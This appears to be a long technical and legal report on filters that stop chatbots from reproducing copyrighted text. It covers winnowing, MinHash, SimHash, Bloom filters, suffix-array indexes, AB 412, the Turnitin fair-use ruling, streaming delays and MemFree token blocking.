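Winnowing is a rule for choosing hashes that closes these gaps. The operator sets two lengths. The noise threshold, k, is the length of the n-grams, and the program ignores any match shorter than this. The guarantee threshold, t, is the length from which it finds every match. The program slides a window over the list of hashes, with room for

w = t − k + 1

hashes at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If there is a tie, it keeps the rightmost. The hashes it keeps are the document's fingerprints.

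This example uses the first twelve words of the lighthouse sentence, with k = 3 words and t = 6 words, so w = 4. The hashes below are invented, and the ones the program keeps are in bold.

| 3-gram | Hash |
|---|---|
| the lighthouse keeper | 61 |
| lighthouse keeper carried | **27** |
| keeper carried his | 84 |
| carried his old | 45 |
| his old brass | 90 |
| old brass lantern | **33** |
| brass lantern down | 72 |
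| lantern down the | 58 |
| down the narrow | **19** |
| the narrow stairs | 66 |

The first window contains the hashes 61, 27, 84 and 45, the smallest of which is 27. The smallest hash is also 27 in the second window, 33 in the next three, and 19 in the last two.

Suppose a chatbot now writes "She found his old brass lantern down the well". The seven hashes of this sentence might be 52, 76, 90, 33, 72, 58 and 41. The smallest hash in every window is 33, which is also one of the original's fingerprints, so the program finds the match. The match is guaranteed because the six shared words contain four shared 3-grams, enough to fill a window, and those four hashes have the same minimum whatever surrounds them.

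In the version of the full sentence with three changed words, winnowing with these settings will certainly find the runs of 7 and 8 words. It may find the run of 5, and it ignores the run of 2.

The method saves space because neighboring windows usually have the same minimum. When the window moves one step, the old and new windows together cover w + 1 hashes. The program needs a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at one of the two ends. With random hashes, the probability of this, and so the share of hashes the program keeps, is

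density = 2 / (w + 1)

Schleimer and colleagues proved that any method that chooses hashes from each window by its contents alone must keep at least 1.5 / (w + 1) of the hashes, where w is the number of hashes in a window. In their test on web pages, with 50-character n-grams and a window of 100 hashes, winnowing kept 1.99 percent of the hashes, close to the predicted 1.98 percent. These settings guarantee that the program finds any shared run of at least 149 characters.

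Aiken has run a plagiarism service called MOSS since 1997, mainly for programming assignments, and it came to use a version of winnowing. It looks up each document's fingerprints in a shared index, groups the matches by document and reports the largest. Teachers can submit the code they handed out to the class so that MOSS ignores matches with it. In informal trials, the people who built the service found that each type of document has a fairly sharp noise threshold. Most matches above it are real copying, but many obvious false positives appear slightly below it. They also found that replacing every variable name with the same symbol and increasing k by one worked as well as a much more elaborate way of matching renamed variables.

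### Summaries of whole documents

Some methods compress an entire document into a few bytes. Search engines use them to find duplicate pages, and AI developers use them to remove duplicates from training data.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, showed that a small sample is enough. When a program hashes all the n-grams of both documents, every distinct n-gram is equally likely to have the smallest hash, so the probability that the smallest hash belongs to a shared n-gram is the Jaccard similarity. The program keeps the 100 smallest hashes from each document. To compare two documents, it merges their lists, takes the 100 smallest hashes from the merged list and counts how many are in both original lists. If 80 are, the estimated similarity is 0.8.

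Broder recommended 100 to 200 hashes per document, which take up 300 to 800 bytes. He and his colleagues used this method to group more than 30 million web pages by similarity.

SimHash, invented by Moses Charikar, produces a single short fingerprint. The program hashes each word to a string of bits. For each position, it adds the word's weight if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. The sign of the total gives the final bit. Here is an invented example with three words, each with a weight of 1, and four bits:

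| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeper (1010) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| lantern (1100) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| stairs (0110) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Fingerprint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If "steps", with the hash 0101, replaces "stairs", the fingerprint becomes 1100, and only one bit changes. An ordinary hash would change completely.

In *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007) tested 64-bit SimHash fingerprints on eight billion web pages at Google. The fingerprints took up 64 GB. The researchers judged samples of page pairs by hand and chose a limit of three differing bits. At that limit, about three quarters of the reported pairs were real near-duplicates, and the method found about three quarters of the near-duplicates in the sample.

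Searching for every possible variant of a fingerprint would be slow, because there are 41,664 ways to change exactly three of 64 bits. One of their designs instead splits each fingerprint into four blocks of 16 bits. Three changed bits can affect at most three blocks, so at least one block stays the same. The program keeps four copies of the list, each sorted by a different block, and searches each copy for exact matches on that block. This leaves about 262,000 candidates per copy to check. A design with 20 copies leaves about eight per copy.

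Both methods are poor at finding a short extract from a long book. If a chatbot copies 500 words of a 100,000-word novel, a sample of 100 hashes will contain less than one shared hash on average. Broder also described a sample that can estimate containment, but it keeps a smaller fraction of the hashes for longer documents. For this novel it would keep one in 512, so only about one of the extract's 491 n-grams would be in the sample. He warned that this makes estimates error-prone for very short documents inside much longer ones. A filter could divide each novel into short passages and summarize them separately, but it would need hundreds of summaries per book, and a copied extract could straddle two passages.

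### Bloom filters

Sometimes a filter only needs to check whether an n-gram occurs anywhere in the reference corpus. A Bloom filter can do this with far less memory than a table of hashes. OpenAI uses one, as do the research systems MemFree and BloomScrub.

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions, each of which turns an n-gram into a position in the row. (Here k is the number of hash functions, not the noise threshold.)

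- **Insertion.** The program computes the k positions for an n-gram and sets those bits to 1.
- **Query.** The program computes the k positions for an n-gram from the answer. If any of those bits is 0, nobody inserted the n-gram, because insertion would have set it to 1. If they are all 1, the n-gram is probably in the corpus, but other n-grams may have set the same bits by chance.

A Bloom filter therefore never misses an n-gram it contains, but it produces some false hits. Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, derive how many. Inserting n items sets a random bit kn times, and each time, a given bit escapes with probability 1 − 1/m. The probability that it is still 0 at the end is

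(1 − 1/m)^(kn) ≈ e^(−kn/m)

A false hit requires k bits that are all 1, so its probability is

f = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A larger k gives each query more chances to find a 0, but it also fills the row faster. The best value is (m/n) × ln 2, or about 0.69 times the number of bits per item, which leaves half the bits at 0.

Consider a reference corpus of 10,000 novels of 100,000 words each. They contain about one billion overlapping ten-word n-grams. At 10 bits each, the filter takes up 10 billion bits, or 1.25 GB. The best number of hash functions is 6.9, so the operator uses seven:

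f = (1 − e^(−0.7))^7 ≈ 0.0082

With 10 bits of memory per n-gram, the false-hit rate is about 0.8 percent. A 500-word answer contains 491 ten-word n-grams, so an entirely original answer produces about four false hits. Fewer than 2 percent of such answers would produce none, so a filter that reacted to a single hit would flag nearly all of them. Even with 20 bits per n-gram, about one in 30 original answers would produce a false hit.

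It is much cheaper to require several hits in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of five consecutive false hits, starting at a given position, is

0.0082^5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^(−11)

The chance that five consecutive ten-word n-grams all match falsely from a given starting position is about four in a hundred billion. There are 487 possible starting positions, so about one original answer in 55 million would contain such a run. Requiring five consecutive matches also means the filter no longer detects copied passages of 10 to 13 words, because five consecutive ten-word n-grams cover 14 words.

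### When the errors are not independent

Multiplying the five probabilities is correct only if one false hit doesn't make the next more likely. With good hash functions, this holds for different n-grams, even neighbors that share nine of their ten words, because the functions send them to unrelated positions.

A poor hash function can break this rule. In a simple rolling hash, the last character affects only the end of the number, so two n-grams that differ only in their last letter get nearly the same value. Broder and Schleimer et al. both describe easy fixes. Suppose that, with a bad design, each false hit gave the next n-gram a 50 percent chance of being a false hit too. The probability of five in a row would be 0.0082 × 0.5^4, or about 0.0005, which would produce about one false run for every four original answers.

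Repetition causes the same problem even with perfect hash functions. If a chatbot writes "la" fourteen times, all five ten-word n-grams are identical. The filter counts one test five times, so the probability of a false run is still 0.8 percent. Counting only distinct n-grams solves this.

Correct hits also come in runs. If the answer and the corpus contain the same standard legal notice, every hit on that notice is correct, so more memory won't remove those hits.

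The false-hit rate also rises if the filter holds more n-grams than the operator planned for, which can happen when operators merge filters. If two publishers' filters have the same size and hash functions, a program can combine them by setting every bit that is 1 in either. But if each holds a billion n-grams, the merged filter holds two billion in the same 1.25 GB. The false-hit rate then rises from 0.8 percent to about 14 percent, and the share of original answers with a false run of five rises from one in 55 million to about one in 40.

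Removing a work is difficult too. The program can't set its bits back to 0, because other works may use the same bits. A counting Bloom filter replaces each bit with a small counter that goes up with each insertion and down with each removal. Four bits per counter are usually enough, but that makes the filter four times as large, or 5 GB in this example.

### Data Portraits

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, built a Bloom filter for the Pile, a public collection of training text. They stored non-overlapping 50-character n-grams from the collection and checked every overlapping 50-character n-gram of the query. Because only the stored text skips n-grams, the program can find a shared passage even if it starts at a different position in the query. Any shared run of at least 99 characters must contain a complete stored n-gram. When hits are exactly 50 characters apart, the program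 joins them into a longer match.

The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3 percent of the size of the text, or about 14 bits per n-gram. The researchers chose a length of 50 characters partly because strings that long rarely repeat. In a large part of the Pile, only 1.6 percent of them occurred more than once, compared with 7.5 percent of 25-character strings and 79 percent of 10-character strings.

To test the filter, they mixed passages from the Pile with paragraphs from *New York Times* articles published about three years after the collection was made. The filter classified every document correctly, in 0.015 seconds each. A full-text search engine was equally accurate but took 11 seconds. This was an easy test because each document was either entirely in the collection or new, so it doesn't show how well the filter finds a copied paragraph in an otherwise original answer. The test also checked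 the false-hit formula. On the new articles, the false-hit rate was 0.07 percent, slightly below the planned 0.1 percent, and no two hits joined into a longer match. Some of the isolated hits were real matches, such as the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" with its punctuation.

A Bloom filter also lets a company share a reference corpus without handing over the text. The protection is limited, because anyone can test guesses against the filter. If it contained every overlapping n-gram, someone with the opening of a novel could try each possible next word, keep the one that matched and continue to the end. If the n-grams were placed end to end without overlapping, they would have to guess 50 characters at a time.

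A Bloom filter can't identify which work a match came from, so StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, had a two-stage check. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, describes an extension for a popular code editor that first checked the model's output against a 26 GB Bloom filter of its training data. Users could then search a full index for the source. Marone and Van Durme ran the first stage for live users on one rented machine with 32 GB of memory, and most checks took tens of milliseconds.

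### Indexes that find the source

A suffix array can find a passage of any length and return every place where it occurs. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores their starting positions in that order. For "The fog hid the ship and the fog bell", counting by words, the result is:

| Starting word | Suffix |
|---|---|
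| 6 | and the fog bell |
| 9 | bell |
| 8 | fog bell |
| 2 | fog hid the ship and the fog bell |
| 3 | hid the ship and the fog bell |
| 5 | ship and the fog bell |
| 7 | the fog bell |
| 1 | the fog hid the ship and the fog bell |
| 4 | the ship and the fog bell |

The array is just the left column. Every occurrence of "the fog" is at the start of some suffix, and sorting has put those suffixes next to each other. The program finds them by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating with the half that remains. Even with a trillion entries, this takes about 40 steps.

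In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for collections totaling five trillion tokens. Each token takes seven bytes, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. One machine indexed a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and the index filled 10 terabytes of disk. Counting an n-gram of any length then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index stays on disk, so searching it needs little memory.

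Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this kind of index to trace a chatbot's answers to its training data. Their system covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with their data. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest matching run from each position in the answer and drops runs that lie inside longer ones. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
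2. It keeps the runs whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favors long runs and rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the conversation.

The first step needs only one search per position. Suppose the answer contains "the fog horn", which isn't in the example above. In the sorted list, it would go between "the fog hid…" and "the ship…". One of these two neighboring suffixes must share the longest beginning with the phrase, so the program compares the phrase with both and finds that the longest match is "the fog".

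In a test on 98 conversations, the system ran on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disks, and took an average of 4.5 seconds to trace an answer of about 460 tokens. That is quick enough to show sources after an answer appears, but a filter that had to finish before the user saw anything would cause a noticeable delay.

OLMoTrace is a research tool, and a filter would need different rules. Runs end with the sentence, so a copied page appears as a series of separate matches. The second step always selects some runs, even if the answer contains only common phrases, so a highlight does not indicate unusual copying. The researchers also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model to write the passage.

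The main drawback of a suffix array is its size, which the infini-gram mini system of Xu and colleagues greatly reduces with a structure called an FM-index. The system keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. It replaces the text with a list of the characters that come before each suffix, arranged in the sorted order of the suffixes, and uses shorter codes for common characters. A program can work backwards from this data to recover the missing entries and the original text. The index is 44 percent of the size of the text, while Xu and colleagues put earlier exact-search indexes at two to 29 times its size.

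The smaller index is slower because recovering the missing parts requires many extra disk reads. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds. A string of 1,000 characters took 8 seconds in one collection and 25 in another. The system searches characters instead of tokens, so a match doesn't depend on how a model's software splits words into tokens.

Suffix arrays and FM-indexes both contain the full text in a recoverable form. An operator who opens one to the public may expose the works in it, since a user can start with a known phrase and keep asking what comes next.

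These indexes also match only exact runs of text. If a chatbot changes one word in a long copied passage, they still find the text on either side, but in code, renaming a variable that appears on every line can leave only short fragments to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods to deal with this. An embedding model trained on both original and renamed code first picks the 100 most similar snippets, using an index whose search time grows only slowly with the size of the collection. Winnowing then ranks those 100 by their shared fingerprints.

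The researchers tested the system on a collection of 100,000 snippets, with some names in the queries replaced by random strings. For 30-token fragments, it ranked the correct source about as highly as winnowing alone. For fragments of 60 tokens or more, it did up to 5.4 percent better. The test used pieces cut from known files instead of real chatbot output, and the collection was far smaller than the billions of files they have in mind.

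### How the methods compare

The memory figures below are for the 10,000 novels in the Bloom filter example, except in the last row. They assume ten-word n-grams, with eight bytes for each hash and eight for its location. Winnowing has a guarantee threshold of 19 words. The speeds come from collections of very different sizes, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Memory | Speed | Tolerance of edits | Can it name the source? |
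|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole text | 5.7 GB | about 5 seconds, rising with the size of the collection | depends on the measure | yes |
| Table of all hashes | 16 GB | one lookup per n-gram | finds unchanged runs of 10 words | yes, with the position |
| Winnowing | 2.9 GB | one lookup per fingerprint | always finds unchanged runs of 19 words, and some from 10 words | yes, with the position |
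| MinHash | 3 to 8 MB | quick for each pair of documents | tolerates scattered changes but misses short extracts | yes, the document |
| SimHash | 80 KB, or more with extra sorted copies | a million lookups in under 100 seconds on about 200 machines | tolerates scattered changes but misses short extracts | yes, the document |
| Bloom filter | 1.25 GB | about 15 milliseconds per document | finds unchanged runs of 10 words, or 14 if it requires five hits | no |
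| Suffix array | about 9.5 GB on disk | under 20 milliseconds per n-gram, or 4.5 seconds to trace an answer | finds unchanged runs of any length | yes, with the position |
| FM-index | about 2.5 GB on disk | from under a second to 25 seconds per string | finds unchanged runs of any length | yes, with the position |
| Embeddings, then winnowing | about 4 KB per code snippet, plus fingerprints | slows only slightly as the collection grows | tolerates renamed variables | yes, as a ranked list |

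## Which works a filter can recognize

A filter recognizes only the works in its reference corpus, however good its matching is. An operator can build that corpus from five main kinds of material, each of which omits some works.

| Reference corpus | Who can build it | What it leaves out | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the training data | the developer, or anyone if the data is public | works published after training, and pages the chatbot fetches | each new model has new training data |
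| Passages the model reproduces in tests | mainly the developer | memorized passages that no test prompt brought out | each new or further-trained model reproduces different passages |
| Public web pages or code | anyone who can run a large crawler | paywalled articles, most recent books, private code | pages change and appear every day |
| Works supplied by rights holders | an operator that owners are willing to work with | works whose owners don't take part | owners sell or license rights, or copyrights expire, and nobody updates the record |
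| Licensed databases | anyone who pays the supplier | everything outside the supplier's collection | updates stop when the license ends |

The training data is the obvious choice for catching regurgitation, because a model can't have memorized anything else. Checking every output against all of it looks possible with enough memory, though OpenAI calls this infeasible for its own training datasets, which contain hundreds of billions or trillions of words. For ten trillion words, a Bloom filter with 10 bits for every ten-word n-gram would take up about 12.5 TB, and the more compact design that Marone and Van Durme used for the Pile would take up about 1.7 TB. But a complete index would also include much text that anyone may repeat, such as idioms, software licenses and the Gettysburg Address, so many of its correct matches would be useless.

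OpenAI instead filled its index with sequences that its internal tests had found prone to regurgitation. An index like this is small, but it omits any memorized text that the tests missed. Longer prompts bring out more memorized text, so a developer who tested a model only with short prompts could leave most of what the model can reproduce out of the index.

A crawl of the public web can include yesterday's news, which no finished model has trained on. It also picks up books by accident. According to OpenAI, some and perhaps all of the 212 books in the authors' lawsuit exist, at least in part, on public websites it used for training. A filter built from such pages might recognize a novel that its publisher never put online, but the match would lead to a web address that may be unconnected to the publisher. Code has a similar problem because programmers copy files between projects, so the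 same function can appear under several licenses.

Works from rights holders and licensed databases cover far less, but they usually come with the owner's name and some terms of use.

### The missing list of copyrighted works

Nobody can build the ideal corpus, which would hold every work under copyright and nothing else. Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, and there is no central database to check, as CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, points out.

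The U.S. Copyright Office registers works when their owners apply, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that the Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works and that many owners can register a work without depositing a sample the public can see. A software company, for example, can register its code and keep it secret. The software trade association BSA (2026) adds that no comprehensive, searchable registry links registration numbers to the works themselves. A filter's operator could therefore know that a text is registered and still have no copy to compare with a chatbot's answer.

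All three groups were arguing against AB 412, a California bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. The bill dealt with training data, not output, but it also depended on connecting a legal record to a text. Its terms changed considerably. CCIA and EFF both describe it as requiring developers to keep track of the copyrighted works they train on. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyzes the June 2026 version, which required a search only when an owner asked for one. The owner would send proof of identity and the works' registration numbers, and the developer would then have 30 days to search its training data and list any of those works it found. The developer would also have to look for altered copies and excerpts, using approximate fingerprints where appropriate. A developer that failed to answer could owe $1,000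 for each day of delay.

Supporters argued that owners can't exercise their rights without knowing who has used their work. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they can currently find out only by suing, which isn't feasible for many artists. Artists need this information because copyright law allows two people to own rights in identical works if each created theirs independently. An artist who finds a suspiciously similar AI image therefore has to show that the developer copied the original or had access to it. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's sponsors, said developers would also benefit because they could reassure owners whose work they hadn't used and negotiate licenses with the others. In a Senate hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan stressed that the bill "does not say whether or how models can be trained".

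EFF replied that the bill demanded information that often doesn't exist. It said developers would have to check huge batches of online data against a copyright system that was never designed for this. EFF also expected the burden to fall harder on independent developers and nonprofits than on the largest companies, which can hire lawyers and compliance teams.

This objection is very strong against a duty to list every registered work. It is weaker against a search on request, because the owner who asks for the search presumably has a copy of the work. By August 2026, much of the practical dispute was about who should supply the text. BSA was still objecting that a company would have to either admit it couldn't verify a claim or search for copies of what might be thousands of works. The bill did not let developers demand a copy in a form suitable for training, but they could ask for other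 information they reasonably needed, which might have included fingerprints or a few sample pages.

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee then held it on August 13, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026), and the bill did not become law.

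### Public domain, licensed or the user's own

Even with a complete library of texts, the operator would still have to determine whether each matched work is under copyright. F. Scott Fitzgerald published *The Great Gatsby* in 1925 and died in 1940. In the European Union, copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the novel has been in the public domain there since 2011. In the United States, its copyright ran until the end of 2020. For ten years, a sentence from the novel was free to copy in Paris but protected in New York, and an operator could not have determined its status from the wording alone.

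Licenses are just as hard for a filter to detect. A newspaper may let one AI company display its articles and refuse another. EFF observes that someone may post a story or poem on a forum without indicating who owns it. The user may also own the work. If a novelist asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a chapter she has already published, the correct output will be nearly identical to the copyrighted text.

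To tell these cases apart, a filter would need several kinds of metadata for each work:

- its title, author and edition, with the date of publication and the date of the author's death
- the owner of the rights in each country
- any licenses, including who may use the work, for what and until when
- the passages that the work itself quotes from other sources

It would also need to know what rights the user has, which no catalog of works contains.

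Quoted passages in reference files are easy to overlook. Google's *Transparency Report* gives examples from video of reference files that lead to invalid claims, such as a news broadcast containing public-domain footage or a song built on a licensed beat. Books have the same problem. Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* quotes the King James Bible, so if the publisher submitted the whole book, a filter would treat the Bible verses as the publisher's property.

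The metadata must also stay current. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who introduced BloomScrub in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, say that it easily accommodates a changing corpus, for example after a new licensing agreement. This is true of adding works, but an ordinary Bloom filter doesn't allow deletions, so if a publisher grants a license, the operator has to rebuild the filter without that publisher's books. Keeping a separate filter for each publisher would avoid the rebuilding but require more lookups for every answer.

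### How YouTube gets its reference files

YouTube has a similar problem with music and video, and its Content ID system relies on owners to supply the works and the metadata. An owner submits a reference file, and YouTube compares users' uploads with it. Under YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID*, the owner must have exclusive rights in every territory where it claims ownership. The rules exclude public-domain material, works under Creative Commons and similar open licenses, and anything the owner has licensed non-exclusively from someone else. Otherwise, an owner could make claims against people who have an equal right to use the material. A sound recording must come with its title, artist and record label. Owners must also split compilations into separate works, as a publisher would have to do with an anthology.

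These requirements make the references more reliable, but few owners can take part. According to YouTube's *Using Content ID*, the system is open only to those with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users upload frequently. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that 4,564 users of the system made those claims. A text filter with the same entry rule would probably cover the big publishers and leave out most poets, bloggers and self-published novelists.

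### Copying works to prevent copying

A program needs the text of a book to compute its fingerprints. Someone therefore usually has to supply a whole novel before a filter can keep it out of a chatbot's answers.

An operator that stores only hashes doesn't have to keep the texts. BloomScrub needs the texts to build its Bloom filter, but it can then check and rewrite answers without them. Copyright owners could compute the hashes themselves and send only those to the operator.

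The drawback of storing only hashes is that the operator needs the texts again to change the matching rule, for example to use shorter n-grams or handle punctuation differently. YouTube has had this problem with an older tool that let some partners submit fingerprints without the media files. It can't automatically update those fingerprints for its latest matching technology, so it replaces them with media files. It may also deactivate a fingerprint that a partner hasn't updated within six months of receiving new fingerprinting software. An operator with only hashes also can't check a match against the original. Hashes don't keep the corpus secret either, since anyone who can submit passages and see which ones the filter blocks can learn something about what the corpus contains.

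The closest US court ruling on keeping whole works for comparison is *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, a case about high-school homework. Judge Traxler (2009) wrote the opinion for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. iParadigms ran Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that compared the fingerprint of each essay with web pages, earlier student papers and commercial databases of articles. If a school chose the archiving option, Turnitin also stored the whole essay to compare with later ones. Four students sued over the archiving. Three of them attended schools that gave a zero for any assignment not sent through Turnitin, so they submitted their essays with a note objecting to the archiving. Their lawyer had registered the copyright in each essay shortly beforehand, but no filter operator could have found the essays in a bookstore or library.

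The court ruled that the archive was fair use, after weighing the four factors in US law:

- **Purpose.** Turnitin made a profit and stored the essays unchanged, but it used them to detect plagiarism, which has nothing to do with what they express. The students showed that paraphrasing could defeat the system and that it sometimes missed even verbatim copying. Traxler answered that a use doesn't have to achieve its purpose perfectly.
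- **Nature of the works.** The essays were unpublished and included fiction and poetry, which usually helps the author. But Turnitin did not publish them, and no employee read them. This factor favored neither side.
- **Amount.** Turnitin copied essentially everything, but only for comparison, so this factor was neutral too.
- **Market.** Archiving might make an essay harder to sell to a student who wanted to cheat. The court held that copyright doesn't protect against this kind of harm, since Turnitin reduced demand for the essay without offering a substitute.

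The students also feared that a college or magazine using Turnitin would mistake their own essays for plagiarism. The court considered this speculative, because people who know the service would recognize an earlier submission by the same author. A teacher reading a report can make that judgment, but a filter that blocks text automatically would need data on who owns each work.

Much of the reasoning in the Turnitin ruling applies to an output filter, which also stores works only to compare them. OpenAI cites the ruling in its brief to defend training its models. The ruling fits training less closely, because a model trained on books generates new text, which Turnitin did not.

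The ruling may help a filter's operator less if the copies are pirated, since Turnitin received its essays through the schools. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes it, a trial judge accepted Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. But the judge wrote that pirating books that were otherwise available was infringement, even if the company immediately put the copies to a transformative use and then discarded them. On that view, a filter built from pirated novels could be unlawful however useful it was. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same federal district that year, another judge found on the evidence presented that Meta's training on books from pirate libraries was fair use. An operator that buys its reference copies or gets them from the owners avoids this dispute.

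## What the system does when it finds a match

When a filter matches part of an answer with a known work, the system's simplest option is to cut the answer off or replace it with a short refusal. Other options keep more of the answer but require more information or more control over the model.

| Response | What the user sees | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse | an answer that breaks off, or an apology | a yes-or-no match |
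| Choose another token | a complete answer with a few altered words | a check at every step and control over which token comes next |
| Rewrite the passage | the same information in other words | the matched passages and another run of a language model |
| Shorten it to a quotation | a sentence or two in quotation marks, and a summary of the rest | the matched passage and the name of the work |
| Show the source and license | the whole passage with a link or notice | an index that finds the source, and a record of its license |

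A Bloom filter alone can't support the last two responses because it can't identify which work matched. Some coding assistants show the source of matching code, which is useful because many software licenses allow copying if the copier keeps a notice. Showing the source is less useful for a novel, since crediting the author does not give anyone permission to print a chapter.

An operator can also discard the answer and run the model again, which Ippolito and colleagues call retroactive censoring. This fails when the model is too likely to produce the passage. If it does so nine times out of ten, there is a 35 percent chance that ten attempts will all contain it. Their version also rejects an answer only if all of it matches, so it accepts an answer that starts with copied text and then diverges.

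### Text that is already on the screen

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying text as the model generates it. A filter that flags 50-token matches can't detect one until the fiftieth token, and by then the user may have read the first 49. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a paper on filters for harmful content, notes that a system that checks only finished answers must either show text immediately and withdraw it later or make every user wait for the full answer.

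A compromise is to hold back only the most recent text. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, holding back 49 tokens delays the display by about one second. A threshold of 100 words, or about 136 tokens, would delay it by nearly three seconds.

Most text doesn't need to wait that long. A filter that looks up ten-token n-grams can release a token once it has checked every n-gram containing that token and found no match. This takes nine more tokens, or about a fifth of a second. The filter needs to hold text longer only while it keeps finding matches, and it can release everything if the run of matches ends below the threshold.

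Cloud providers offer both approaches for their general content filters. By default, Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, holds back chunks of the answer until it has checked them (AWS, *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, 2026). Bedrock also has an asynchronous mode. In the asynchronous mode of Microsoft's Azure service, the filter's signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or about seven times the length of the lighthouse sentence.

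Microsoft warns that text its filter flags late as protected material may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, so a developer who chooses the faster, asynchronous filter may give up some legal protection. AI SDK's help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* addresses complaints that text arrives slowly and in big chunks in the default mode. Users report that switching to the asynchronous filter fixes this.

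Research on harmful content offers two other ideas. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence while the model generates the next one, and releases only sentences that pass. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to estimate from a partial answer whether the rest is likely to be harmful.

A single copied sentence may be shorter than the threshold, so a filter that checks sentence by sentence would have to carry its count over from one sentence to the next. Forecasting looks more promising, since a model that has begun to recite a memorized passage may well continue. In tests with book excerpts, He and colleagues found that most copied runs started near the beginning of the output. Holding text back is therefore most useful in the first few seconds of an answer, when users are also most likely to notice the delay.

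### Choosing another token

MemFree, which Ippolito and colleagues introduced in 2022, blocks a copied passage before the last token of a match appears. The operator first makes a list of n-grams from the works to protect, usually as a Bloom filter. The program then generates the answer in a loop:

1. It runs the model on the prompt and the answer so far, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
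2. It adds each candidate token to the last n − 1 tokens of the text. If the resulting n-gram is on the list, it sets that token's probability to 0.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It samples a token from those that remain, by whatever rule the system normally uses.
5. It adds the token to the text and returns to step 1, until the answer is complete.

If b is the total probability of all the blocked tokens, every other token t gets the new probability

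p′(t) = p(t) / (1 − b)

A program can save work by checking only the token the model would have chosen and moving to the next candidate if that token is on the list.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the list contains all of the novel's ten-word n-grams (MemFree itself uses tokens, not words), and the model has generated "The lighthouse keeper carried his old brass lantern down". The next word has a 94 percent chance of being "the", a 3 percent chance of being "a", a 1 percent chance of being "its", and a 2 percent chance of being something else. The program blocks "the" because it would complete a listed n-gram, and the probability of "a" rises to 0.03/0.06, or 50 percent.

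If the program picks "a", the model may well continue with the novel's next words, "narrow stairs each night". The filter can't block any of the next nine words, because every ten-word n-gram that includes the new "a" is missing from the novel. It next steps in at "passed", the tenth word of a new copied run. If the model then produces "sailed", the result is:

> The lighthouse keeper carried his old brass lantern down *a* narrow stairs each night and counted the ships that *sailed* before the fog came in.

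"A narrow stairs" is bad English, and 23 of the 25 words are still the novelist's.

Ippolito and colleagues published real outputs with similar damage. In a text about hunting, the model had written "The California Department of Fish and". The filter rejected "Wildlife" and then "Game", and the model produced "Wildife". In another output, the model described a football team as "a force to be reckon with". In a passage of Pennsylvania law, the filter rejected "part", "chapter", "section", "subsection" and "article" before it accepted "paragraph". Replacing one of these words with another in a statute can change which provision the text refers to.

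The method prevented nearly all exact copying in a test on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a text collection called the Pile. The researchers blocked ten-token n-grams that occurred at least ten times there. Leaving out the rarer ones helped reduce the Bloom filter to 1.6 GB. When given the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile, the largest model completed more than 12,000 of them exactly without the filter and only four with it. Those four were too rare in the Pile to be on the list. The checks were fast, with 10,000 lookups taking about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

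Most outputs of 50 tokens needed fewer than five changes. They still had a BLEU score of about 0.6 against the original text, close to the 0.67 for the lighthouse sentence with three words changed. Near-copies like these are the method's main weakness.

The researchers also looked for blocked n-grams in the correct answers to standard language tests. In most tests, the filter flagged only slightly more than 1 percent of the n-grams, and the Bloom filter's false hits alone would account for 1 percent. But 89 percent of the reference summaries of US bills contained at least one flagged n-gram. One example is "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", a law's name that a chatbot with this filter could not write in full. The researchers suggest leaving legal documents and Wikipedia off the list, or using longer n-grams.

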